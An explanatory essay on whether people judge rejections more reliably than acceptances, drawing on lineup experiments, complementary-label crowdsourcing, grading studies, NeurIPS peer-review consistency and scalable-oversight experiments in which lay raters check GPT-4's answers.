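*Response bias modulates the confidence accuracy relationship for both positive identifications* (2024) reports two experiments in which, when people became more reluctant to pick anyone, their confidence became a better guide to the accuracy of their rejections and a worse guide to the accuracy of their identifications. Signal detection theory explains the improvement for rejections. Cautious witnesses reject some lineups in which nobody looks familiar and others in which somebody looks quite familiar, so their confidence can reflect a wider range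 of familiarity.

Caution about saying "yes" therefore makes the average "no" less reliable, but it may make confidence ratings better at separating correct rejections from wrong ones. When right and wrong answers are equally common, a judge who sees one answer at a time, with d′ = 1 and no bias, is right in 69% of rejections. If the judge's criterion for saying "yes" rises by half a standard deviation, only 63% are right.

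The same problem can arise whenever a single verdict covers several things, for example when a rater calls a long AI answer wrong without marking the faulty claims. A listener learns less about any one item from a "no" about the whole set than from a "no" about that item alone, and adding a confidence rating doesn't solve this if nobody knows which items the doubt concerns.

### Judging that something is absent

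"None of these people is the culprit" is also a claim that something is absent, and people seem to be worse at judging how reliable such claims are. In a 2020 study by Matan Mazor, Karl Friston and Stephen Fleming, participants looked at noisy images, said whether each contained a faint pattern, and rated their confidence. Participants' confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right when they said the pattern was absent than when they said it was present.

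Unequal spreads in the strength of people's impressions could produce this difference. Suppose impressions vary around 0 when there is no pattern and around 1 when there is one. If the spread is the same in both cases, very weak and very strong impressions are equally informative. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, an impression of −2 means a 92% chance that the pattern is absent, and an impression of 3 means a 92% chance that it is present.

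Now suppose that the spread is a quarter larger when the pattern is present, because people sometimes see it clearly and sometimes miss it entirely. An impression of 3 then means a 95% chance that the pattern is present, but an impression of −2 means only a 75% chance that it is absent, since people who see nothing may have missed it.

In Smith and colleagues' experiment, witnesses' confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy when they said that a particular face wasn't the culprit's. A witness looking at one face may notice, for example, that the nose is wrong. The experiments above therefore don't show that people are poor at judging their own rejections in general.

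With a proof, "yes" is the answer that requires an absence of errors. If errors in different steps are independent, someone who is 98% sure of each of 20 steps should be only about 67% sure of the whole proof.

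## Do crowd workers label more reliably when asked what something is not?

Machine-learning researchers looking for cheaper data have run something close to a fair test of elimination, in which some people picked the right option and others ruled out a wrong one.

A classifier, a program that sorts photographs into classes such as "cat" and "truck", usually learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled. Developers often buy these labels from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) proposed asking for complementary labels, such as "not a truck", instead of ordinary ones. They expected these to be cheaper because naming a wrong class should be much easier than finding the right one in a long list. They did not measure the saving, and a computer generated the complementary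 labels in their experiments.

A classifier can learn from such labels. Suppose there are ten classes and each photograph gets one complementary label, drawn at random from the nine wrong classes. About one in nine photographs of dogs, trucks and so on will be labelled "not a cat", but no photograph of a cat will be. With enough examples, the classifier can use this difference to learn what cats look like.

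Ishida and colleagues proved that their method approaches the best classifier of its type as the number of labels grows. But each label provides less information when there are more classes. With 500 handwritten digits per class, their classifiers were about 95% accurate on three classes and below 60% on ten.

### Naming a class that doesn't fit

*CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) collected complementary labels from workers on Mechanical Turk. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes (four kinds of vehicle and six of animal), and from a related collection with 20 broader classes. Workers saw a photograph with four class names drawn at random and chose any one that did not fit. Three workers labelled each photograph, and each worker got a new draw of names.

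The workers mistakenly named the right class 3.93% of the time with ten classes and 2.80% with twenty. On two sets of more complex photographs, the figures were 5.19% and 3.21%.

For comparison, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had workers on the same website give the CIFAR photographs ordinary labels, known as CIFAR-N. About 18% of those labels were wrong with ten classes and 25.6% with twenty. Elimination looks far more reliable on raw error rates, but not after allowing for guessing.

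| | Ten classes | Twenty classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels: workers' errors | 18% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary labels: random guesser's errors | 90% | 95% |
| **Share of the guesser's errors avoided** | **80%** | **73%** |
| Complementary labels: workers' errors | 3.93% | 2.80% |
| Complementary labels: random guesser's errors | 10% | 5% |
| **Share of the guesser's errors avoided** | **61%** | **44%** |

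The error rates for complementary labels are also low partly because workers often had no chance to go wrong. With ten classes, the right name is among the four shown only 40% of the time, and otherwise every choice is correct. Dividing the 3.93% error rate by 40% shows that workers eliminated the right class in about 9.8% of the cases where they could. With twenty classes, the right name appears 20% of the time, and workers eliminated it in 14% of those cases. Clicking at random would eliminate it 25% of the time it appears.

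These error rates are much higher than the equal-ability benchmark predicts. Someone who picks the right class out of ten 82% of the time has a d′ of about 2.55, and should eliminate the right answer from four options only about 0.3% of the time. The workers made this mistake more than thirty times as often. Even if feelings of rightness vary 25% more for right answers than for wrong ones, the predicted rate is still only about 0.6%.

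### Why workers made so many mistakes

It is hard to believe that so many workers looked at a frog and thought "frog" was the worst of four descriptions. The benchmark assumes that everyone understands the task and tries, but some of these workers probably misunderstood it or didn't try.

If a fifth of all answers were random clicks and the rest were correct, 18% of ordinary labels would be wrong, which is the rate Wei and colleagues found. With the same share of random clicks, workers would eliminate the right class 5% of the time when it was shown, so careless clicking would explain about half of the 9.8%.

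Misread instructions could explain the rest. A worker who overlooks the "not", which the ordinary question doesn't contain, will answer wrongly whenever the right name appears. Such workers would account for the difference if they gave one answer in twenty, or about one in fourteen with twenty classes. Most workers clearly understood the question, since they tended to choose animal names for photographs of vehicles, but a small minority who misread it would be enough.

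An AI model's results also suggest that the photographs were not the main problem. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the same protocol, a model that handles images and text mistakenly named the right class only 0.24% of the time, or in about 0.6% of the cases where the right name was shown.

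The two groups of workers may also have differed in how carefully they worked. Workers in both studies earned three cents for ten photographs, which gave them a reason to hurry. Wei and colleagues found that ten photographs took 47 seconds on average, so base pay was about $2.30 an hour. They also encountered automated programs posing as workers, blocked people whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and paid bonuses to those who completed more tasks.

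Quality control can make a large difference. In an earlier project on CIFAR-10, researchers set no time limit and removed participants who did badly on easy photographs. Only about 5% of the ordinary labels were wrong, compared with 18% in Wei and colleagues' study. A difference in quality control could therefore account for the whole gap between the ordinary and complementary labels. Wang and colleagues, however, enlarged the photographs to 200 by 200 pixels, which should have given elimination an advantage, because the workers who gave ordinary labels for ten classes saw them at 32 by 32.

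So the comparison can't establish that people are worse at eliminating wrong answers. But it is the closest thing to a direct test on the same material, and the result goes against the popular belief that people are better at it.

### What a complementary label is worth

Workers could choose any wrong class they were shown, and they preferred obvious ones. With ten classes, they often chose "airplane" and "automobile". On one of the harder sets, they favoured "pizza" and "torch" over "cardigan" and "alp", and with twenty classes they favoured short, concrete names such as "fish" and "people". Labelling a dog "not an airplane" is safe but doesn't help a classifier tell dogs from cats.

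Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the workers' labels and on error-free labels generated by computer. On ten classes, the best of ten methods was 38% accurate with the workers' labels and 64% with the computer's. The same kind of network reached 83% with error-free ordinary labels, which say what a photograph shows. On twenty classes, several methods fell from about 21% with the computer's labels to 8% with the workers'. One method still reached 20% with the workers' labels, but only because the researchers gave it data on how often workers named each class for photographs of every other class.

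To find the cause, they removed the wrong labels in stages, and accuracy rose towards the level reached with computer-generated labels. The workers' preference for certain names mattered much less. An error rate of 4% can reduce accuracy so much because a correct complementary label rules out only one of nine wrong classes, while a mistaken one trains the classifier to rule out the correct class.

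Using all three workers' labels for each photograph raised the best result to about 50%. Wei and colleagues reached about 85% with a standard training method and one ordinary label per photograph, even though about 18% of those labels were wrong. Their network was somewhat larger, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap. The base pay per label was the same, so the complementary labels were much worse value for money.

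The difference in information is even larger. If errors are spread evenly, an ordinary label that is wrong 18% of the time conveys about 2.1 bits about which of ten classes is right. A complementary label that is wrong 3.93% of the time conveys about 0.04 bits. Workers needed about five seconds to give an ordinary label, so they would have to give a complementary one in about a tenth of a second to convey as much information per second.

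This calculation leaves out the workers' tendency to name an animal when the photograph shows a vehicle, and a vehicle when it shows an animal. A classifier can learn something extra from that tendency, but even a label that always revealed whether a photograph showed an animal or a vehicle would convey slightly less than one bit.

Ishida and colleagues were right that long lists are a burden. When Wei and colleagues offered workers all 100 classes of a larger collection at once, labeling one photograph took five to six minutes. The researchers kept ordinary labels but had workers first choose one of 20 broad groups and then one of the four to six classes within it. Workers then averaged less than 90 seconds for five photographs, but the task was still hard, and about 40% of their labels were wrong.

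### Getting more out of "not this"

Researchers have recently found ways to train much better classifiers from complementary labels, including one that uses the workers' mistakes. A worker who wrongly says that a frog is "not a frog" has named the right class, so the label is useful once it is known to be wrong. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) compares each photograph with 2,000 correctly labelled ones and flags it if it looks most like the class that the worker ruled out. On the ten-class labels from *CLImage*, it flagged 1,990 photographs, and 99.7% of the flags were correct. Dropping those labels raised the classifier's accuracy from 42% to 80%, and reusing them as ordinary labels raised it to 86%.

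These results depend heavily on outside help. Training on the 2,000 correct labels alone gives about 72%. The program that judged which photographs looked alike had itself learned from the correct labels of the training photographs, so the researchers describe its quality as an upper bound.

The other advance is in choosing which names the labeller sees. With 100 classes, "not a truck" leaves 99 possibilities, and classifiers trained on randomly chosen complementary labels are about 5% accurate. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices*, the researchers had a computer sort the photographs into groups of similar-looking images. They drew four names for each group and offered the same four for every photograph in it. With an AI model as the labeller, the classifiers reached about 47% accuracy on 100 classes and 32% on 200.

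Ordinary labels from the same AI model led to only 36% and 17%, but the two methods differed in more than the kind of judgement they required. Because each group has its own four names, even a name chosen at random would give some information about the group. The complementary-label method also used five correctly labelled photographs per class to learn what each label implied. Much of elimination's advantage may therefore come from the sorting rather than from the labeller's ability to recognise wrong answers.

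### One class at a time

Ishida and colleagues also suggested asking workers a simpler question, whether the photograph belongs to one randomly chosen class. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary one. If there are ten classes and workers make no mistakes, the answer conveys 0.47 bits on average, about three times as much as a complementary label alone.

Most mistakes would be "yes" answers. A worker with a d′ of 2.55 and a criterion midway between the peaks would answer about 90% of these questions correctly, whether the class was right or wrong. Because the randomly chosen class is wrong nine times out of ten, about 99% of the worker's "no" answers would be correct, but only half of the "yes" answers would be.

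The problem is smaller when the proposed class is usually plausible. Wei and colleagues report that the original CIFAR labels, against which both studies count errors, were made this way. Search engines supplied images for each class name, and students paid by the hour rejected those that did not belong. Very few errors remained after a further check.

### Letting workers name several possibilities

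Workers who can't decide between two classes could also report both. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, give the example of one worker who hesitates between a cheetah and a leopard and another who hesitates between a cheetah and a jaguar. If each has to pick one, they may say "leopard" and "jaguar", and the right answer, "cheetah", gets no votes. It gets two votes and wins if they can each tick both of their candidates.

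In *Candidate labeling for crowd learning*, Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez (2018) used simulated workers to compare ticking several classes with choosing one. They split each worker's vote equally among the classes ticked. In the reported comparisons, five workers who could tick several classes did as well as 10 to 20 who had to choose one.

The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit. Simulated workers who had to choose one class drew it at random, according to how likely each class seemed. Those who could tick several made several such draws, so they had more chances to include the right class. Real people who must choose one can name the class they think most likely. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues do cite a 2017 study by Banerjee and Gurari in which real workers answered faster when they could tick several boxes.

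Paid workers might also tick everything to be safe. Shah and colleagues proved that no payment rule can guarantee that people tick exactly the options they think have any chance of being right. The rule has to reduce pay for extra ticks, or people would tick every option, but then they can expect to earn more by leaving a sufficiently unlikely option unticked.

They therefore assume that people treat very small chances as zero, and they hide questions with known answers among the others. A worker who fails to tick the right answer on even one of these loses the whole bonus. Otherwise, each wrong option ticked cuts the bonus by a fixed percentage. Suppose the cut is 15% and the person in the river example answers one such question. Ticking only the Danube would earn 40% of the bonus on average. Ticking the Danube, Volga and Rhine would earn 61%, and adding the Loire would lower that to 58%,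 so the person should tick three.

Shah and colleagues tried the idea on Mechanical Turk in three experiments, each with more than 200 workers, on identifying languages, animals and textures. Workers ticked two or three options in over 40% of responses, and they answered differently under this payment rule than when the bonus was fixed. Crowd workers, like students, evidently have partial knowledge and will report it when they can. The researchers left it to later work to test whether combining such answers produces more accurate labels than combining single choices.

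## Can people recognise work better than their own, or only work that is worse?

The crowd workers in the labelling studies knew what frogs and trucks look like. Judging is harder when the judge knows less than the person who did the work. An average chess player can see that a beginner has thrown away a queen, but may not be able to tell which of two grandmasters played better. If all judgement works like this, people can weed out bad work but can't choose the best.

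*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) argues that doing something well often takes the same skills as judging whether anyone has done it well. For example, someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice when other people do.

Suppose a test has 20 questions, ordered from easy to hard, each with five options. A grader with no answer key gets the first 12 right and the last eight wrong, then marks students' papers by comparing them with these answers. The students also get the easier questions right and the harder ones wrong. When the grader and a student both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option one time in four.

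| Questions the student got right | Mark from this grader | "Wrong" verdicts that are correct | Mark if knowledge is scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 14 of 14 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 14 | 6 of 6 | 8 |
| 16 | 13 | 3 of 7 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 0 of 8 | 12 |

The marks a grader gives rise with the students' ability until the students are as good as the grader, then fall. A student who makes a few of the grader's own mistakes gets a higher mark than one who makes none. The grader can therefore rank work below their own level but not work above it.

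The grader's "wrong" verdicts are all correct on the weaker papers and all mistaken on the perfect one, which is a problem for relying on elimination judgements.

In the last column, everyone knows a random selection of the answers instead of the easiest ones. The grader still gives a perfect paper only 12, but now ranks all five papers correctly. So a grader can underrate the best work and still recognise that it is the best.

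The example also assumes that graders learn nothing from the papers they mark. That is reasonable for a list of ticked boxes, but less so for work that includes an explanation. Anyone who can multiply can check Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, even though very few people could have found them.

### Weak and strong students as graders

Kruger and Dunning tested their argument on 84 Cornell students who had taken a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter each looked at five other students' papers and estimated how many questions each paper had got right. The scores on those five papers had the same average and spread as the whole group's scores.

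The strong students were better graders. The correlation between their estimates and the true scores averaged 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. Their estimates were off by about 1.8 questions per paper, compared with 3.5.

The weak students had averaged 9.2 on the test and the strong students 16.4, while the class average was 13.3, so most of the papers were probably better than the weak students' own and worse than the strong students' own. But Kruger and Dunning did not report separate results for papers above and below each grader's level. The weak students may have been equally poor at judging papers better and worse than their own. The groups were also small, and the difference in correlations was only just statistically significant.

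Grading better papers did not lead the weak students to lower their estimates of their own scores. They first thought they had outscored about 61% of the class, and afterwards they said 65%, a change that could be due to chance. They had actually outscored about 10%. The strong students raised their estimate from 70% to 80%, closer to the true figure of 89%.

### The flawed evaluator

Dunning (2015) argues in *On Identifying Human Capital* that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they miss incompetence in themselves and genius in others. He calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator".

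Dunning tested the second half of that claim in experiments with Jeremy Cone. People took a logical reasoning test, then estimated the scores of other students, some of whom had done terribly and some perfectly. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, Dunning says that everyone recognised a student who got perhaps 4 of 20 questions right, but people thought a perfect scorer had got only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates did not help. In You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript*, Dunning describes a similar result for financial literacy.

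These are averages from interviews, without sample sizes or any measure of how much people varied. *Vita* (Dunning, 2025) still lists the paper on this subject, *The Cassandra quandary*, as in preparation. The results should therefore count for less than a published experiment.

Even if the averages are exactly right, they don't show that people are good at spotting poor work. If each question had five options, a student who guessed every answer would get about 4 right. That student would also match any answer key on about 4 questions, even one written by a grader who knew nothing. So a grader could give the worst students accurate marks without being able to recognise any mistakes.

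The averages also don't show that people can't rank good work. The grader in the last column of the table gives 4 to the student who got 4 right and 12 to the perfect scorer, much as Dunning's participants did, but still ranks every paper correctly. To test this, we would need to know how people ranked students who scored 14, 17 and 20. Dunning says that people agreed on who performed worst but not on who performed best, but gives no figures.

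*Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning, 2026) describes more recent work on true and false scientific headlines. People who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true headlines, but their "real superpower" was rejecting false ones. This seems to be evidence that expertise mainly helps people eliminate wrong answers.

However, Dunning also found that people lean towards calling such statements true, and that bias alone could produce the difference. Suppose two people set their criterion half a standard deviation on the trusting side of the midpoint. If one has a d′ of 0.5 and the other 1.5, the second person correctly judges 12 percentage points more of the true headlines (89% against 77%) and 20 points more of the false ones (60% against 40%). Knowledge makes more difference on false headlines because novices who believe most headlines already do well on true ones.

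### Statistical objections

Kruger and Dunning's paper is best known for its findings about how people judge themselves, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Low scorers, like the weak students in the grammar study, tend to overestimate how well they did.

Critics argue that much of this overestimation is a statistical artefact. People's estimates of their own scores are only loosely related to their actual scores, so the lowest scorers tend to guess too high and the highest scorers too low, an effect called regression to the mean. Social Science Space (2023) adds that people with the lowest scores have the most room to overestimate, and that most people, skilled or not, think they are better than average.

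Fortune (2023) criticises the use of percentiles, which make the error look much larger than it is. The bottom quarter in the grammar study overestimated their percentile by 51 points, but their score by only 3.7 questions out of 20.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the point about regression and replied that it should affect the top and bottom quarters equally, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were much larger. But if everyone also tends to think they are above average, that will add to the bottom quarter's overestimates and cancel some of the top quarter's underestimates.

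Their better reply is an experiment in which 140 students solved ten versions of Wason's four-card problem. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 of them on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half the students then had a short lesson in the logic. When everyone reviewed their own answers, the bottom-quarter students who had taken the lesson correctly judged 9.3 of the ten as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The lesson came after the test, so regression to the mean can't explain the improvement.

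This measure is also flawed, because nearly all of these students' answers were wrong, and anyone who called every answer wrong would have judged about 9.7 correctly. The lesson probably did teach them to see their mistakes, but a general loss of confidence would have produced similar scores.

The debate about self-assessment continues. According to UCLA Anderson Review, researchers designed a recent study of chess players to answer the statistical complaints, using official ratings that the players already knew. Weaker players still overrated themselves. This debate has little bearing on the grading study, in which students judged other people's papers. That study's main weaknesses are its small numbers and the lack of a comparison between better and worse papers.

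### Scores and citations in peer review

Peer review offers a larger test. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, each with at least three reviewers per paper. Seven years later they counted the papers' citations. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) concludes that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

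Their main evidence is the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale, so that a few famous papers don't dominate). It was 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among the 414 accepted ones.

Part of this difference is due to restricted range. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts performance much less among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, so the scores varied less and were less able to predict citations.

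If scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top quarter of papers, and scores predict citations equally well at every level, then scores vary only two-thirds as much among accepted papers as among rejected ones. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. By this rough estimate, the narrower range of scores explains about 40% of the gap. The remaining difference, between 0.15 and 0.05, is not quite statistically significant once the uncertainty in both correlations is included.

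Where the papers were published may explain some of the rest. The accepted papers all appeared at the same conference. Some of the rejected ones appeared at other leading conferences, and 177 appeared only on a preprint server. If papers with higher scores reached better venues, those venues may have brought them more citations.

Citations also measure influence, which the scores were not meant to capture. When reviewers separately judged whether a paper might have a major impact, their answers predicted citations among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better (0.25), perhaps because clearly written papers both reassure reviewers and attract readers. So reviewers picked up something about which accepted papers would be cited more, although their main score didn't reflect it.

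The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers, so the correlation of 0.22 does not mean that rejections were reliable either.

### Why agreement can't settle it

Each of the two committees accepted about 50% of the papers the other accepted and rejected about 82% of the papers the other rejected. It again looks as though reviewers can recognise bad work but can't agree on which work is good.

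However, committees that accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 25% of acceptances and 75% of rejections. After correcting for chance, the real committees necessarily did equally well on both.

Let a be the share of papers that each committee accepts, and let s be the share that the first accepts and the second rejects. If the committees are interchangeable, s is also the share that the second accepts and the first rejects. Then:

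chance that an accepted paper is accepted again = 1 − s/a

chance that a rejected paper is rejected again = 1 − s/(1 − a)

Random committees would score a on the first and 1 − a on the second. The chance-corrected figures are therefore:

acceptance: (1 − s/a − a) / (1 − a) = 1 − s / (a(1 − a))

rejection: (1 − s/(1 − a) − (1 − a)) / a = 1 − s / (a(1 − a))

The two figures are equal regardless of what the committees are good at, because each paper that splits the committees counts as both an acceptance and a rejection that the other committee failed to repeat. In 2014 both figures were 0.33.

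Two committees that can recognise only the worst papers can agree as much as two that can recognise only the best. Suppose two committees judge the same 160 papers and each accepts about 40. If both reject the worst 80 and each tosses a coin for every other paper, they will accept about 20 of the same papers. If both instead accept the best 16 and each rolls a die for the other 144, accepting one in six, the overlap is also about 20.

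| | Both recognise the worst half | Both recognise the best tenth | NeurIPS 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Only one accepts | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Both reject | 100 | 100 | 101 |

The real results, from 166 papers, fit either case about equally well, and roughly fit a third in which reviewers are equally uncertain about papers of every quality. After adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half the variation in scores reflected qualities that reviewers agreed on and half reflected individual opinion. They simulated a conference with that much disagreement at every level of quality and found that about 63% of accepted papers would be accepted again. In the real experiment, 50% were, which is within the margin of error for so few papers.

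### The 2021 repeat

The organisers of NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. The committees rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers their counterparts accepted, but accepted only 14.9% of the papers their counterparts rejected. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.35, close to the 2014 figure.

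This figure makes the committees look slightly more consistent than they were, because it includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. A withdrawn paper left both committees, so it counts as an agreed rejection even if one committee would have accepted it. Without those papers, the figure is 0.31.

Besides accepting or rejecting papers, the 2021 committees marked the best ones for talks or special mention and noted which of their other decisions were borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues could therefore calculate how well the committees would have agreed if the conference had been more or less selective.

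The table compares their results with a simple model in which committees are equally uncertain about papers of every quality. In the model, the two committees' opinions have a correlation of 0.56, which reproduces the agreement at the actual acceptance rate. (The real correlation between their final average scores was 0.59.)

| Share of papers accepted | Chance-corrected agreement | Prediction with equal uncertainty |
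|---|---|---|
| 34.4% (borderline rejections let in) | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 22.7% (actual decisions) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 16.0% (borderline acceptances left out) | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 3.1% (talks and special mentions only) | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Agreement falls as the conference becomes more selective, but the model predicts much of that fall. When the conference accepts only the very best papers, a small difference of opinion is enough to change whether a paper gets in.

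One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25. They agreed on three, when the model predicts about six. This is weak evidence that the best papers are especially hard to identify, because a difference that small could be due to chance. The committees also considered how many people a paper might interest, which is partly a matter of taste.

Few of the disputed rejections rested on a decisive refutation. The organisers accepted any paper that either committee had accepted, unless someone had found a "fatal flaw", and they rejected only four papers for that reason. In most of the other cases, the committee that rejected the paper apparently just thought it wasn't good enough. That kind of rejection has none of the logical advantage of finding a bad step in a proof.

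It may not be possible to say which of two good papers is better. When co-authors ranked papers they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time. They knew the work as well as anyone could, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed.

The experiments also could not directly test what happens when reviewers know less than authors, because most of the reviewers were other researchers in the field. Such a test would need reviewers of varying ability and an independent measure of the papers' quality.

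### Which verdict reviewers agree on

In a 1991 review of research on peer review, the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti reported that people who assess grant proposals agree much more about which are unworthy of support than about which deserve it. The same was true of manuscripts in broad fields such as social psychology. But in narrower fields such as nuclear physics, reviewers and editors seemed to agree more on acceptance than on rejection.

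Differences in acceptance rates offer a simpler explanation than a general human talent for spotting bad work, which wouldn't disappear in nuclear physics. Two reviewers of the same manuscript are usually interchangeable, so the result derived for the NeurIPS committees applies to them, and they will agree more often on whichever verdict is more common. Journals in broad fields tend to reject most manuscripts, while physics journals have traditionally accepted most of theirs. With chance-corrected agreement of 0.33, reviewers who accept a quarter of manuscripts will agree on about 50% of acceptances and 83% of rejections. If they accept three-quarters, the two percentages swap.

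## Can raters find errors in AI answers they could not have written?

Unlike the peer-review experiments, research on scalable oversight can test judges who know much less than the author. Lay people judge an AI system's answers to specialist questions, and experts supply the answer key.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Experts wrote the questions or reworded existing ones so that nobody could find the answers just by searching for the text.

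For each question, participants first said how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer, with reasoning, from GPT-4, a 2023 AI model from OpenAI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. After revising their probabilities, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final judgement. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

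Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without checking would have scored 75%.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and their research, which was meant to expose its mistakes, made them more confident still on average. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

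### Finding nothing wrong

Participants' written explanations suggest why. When they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4's answer, they commonly took this as support for it. One participant, who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Failing to find a mistake in an answer is good evidence that the answer is right only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right, and the search never makes a right answer look wrong. If the search exposes 80% of wrong answers, finding no mistake should raise the probability to 94%. If it exposes only 10%, the probability should rise only to 77%. A person who struggles to understand a question about evidence law is probably closer to the 10% case.

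GPT-4's suggested research questions were meant to improve participants' searches, but for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants who received the suggestions moved less far towards right answers than other participants did, but just as far towards wrong ones, so the suggestions made them more hesitant without making them better at finding mistakes.

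In a longer version of the paper (2025), ten other people answered the questions by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Scores in the main experiment clustered around GPT-4's 75%, as they would if most people usually accepted its answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers kept anyone from scoring higher.

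### How good rejections have to be

On a two-option question, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other option. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, and a rater rejects a share W of its wrong answers and a share R of its right ones. Then:

rater's accuracy = p(1 − R) + (1 − p)W

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of p, so checking improves on it only if (1 − p)W is greater than pR. This means that more than half of the rejections must be correct, or:

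W / R > p / (1 − p)

If the AI is right 75% of the time, most rejections will be correct only if raters are more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. Participants in the main experiment were slightly less than three times as likely, so at most about half of their rejections were correct.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model that had answered three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants rejected 72 of its 192 wrong answers, or 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers, so they were only about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. About 41% of their rejections were correct, compared with 80% of their acceptances.

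Participants found errors even less often than the 72 correct rejections suggest. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, participants made a slip, looked elsewhere, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, they noticed contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the right answer from several of them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that such questioning would reveal a model's mistakes if they were consistent with one another.

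Both experiments used lay judges, two-option questions and models that are now outdated. Recchia and colleagues say that they can conclude little from their results about scalable oversight in general, and that people may be less biased when they are experts or when the answers are easier to check.

### Knowing when to defer

An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer four-option questions alone and with an AI assistant they could question. On exam questions from many subjects, people alone and the assistant alone were each right 57% of the time. Together they were right 75% of the time, more than the 66% the assistant reached alone with more elaborate prompting.

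Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people did better on the exam questions when they talked to the assistant less. People sent it an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

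That strategy could account for the whole improvement. If people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess the rest, they will score 57% alone. If they instead accept the assistant's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those questions, they will score 76%. But the assistant was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard. Hard questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would explain why longer ones ended in more mistakes.

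Bowman and colleagues also asked questions about 5,000-word stories, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read them. People alone were 49% accurate, the assistant alone 59%, and the two together 77%. Here the same calculation predicts only 72%, and longer conversations were no less successful. Participants said they asked the assistant for quotations and then looked for them in the story, so they probably found some errors by checking the assistant's claims against the text.

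People who answer the questions they know and defer to an AI on the rest don't need to find errors in unfamiliar answers. This strategy helps less as AI systems learn more of what people know. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, people alone scored 55% on two-option questions, as they would if they knew 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had used the strategy perfectly with an AI that is right 75% of the time, their accuracy would have risen to only about 78%.

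### Trusting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Several recent studies report separately how people respond to correct and incorrect AI answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People kept their first answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed with it, but switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right to disagree.

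People mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI said, and rejected even 66% of the good advice. This makes them seem much better at rejecting bad advice than at accepting good advice. But the AI was right in more than half of the disagreements, so only about 43% of their rejections were correct, compared with 73% of their switches.

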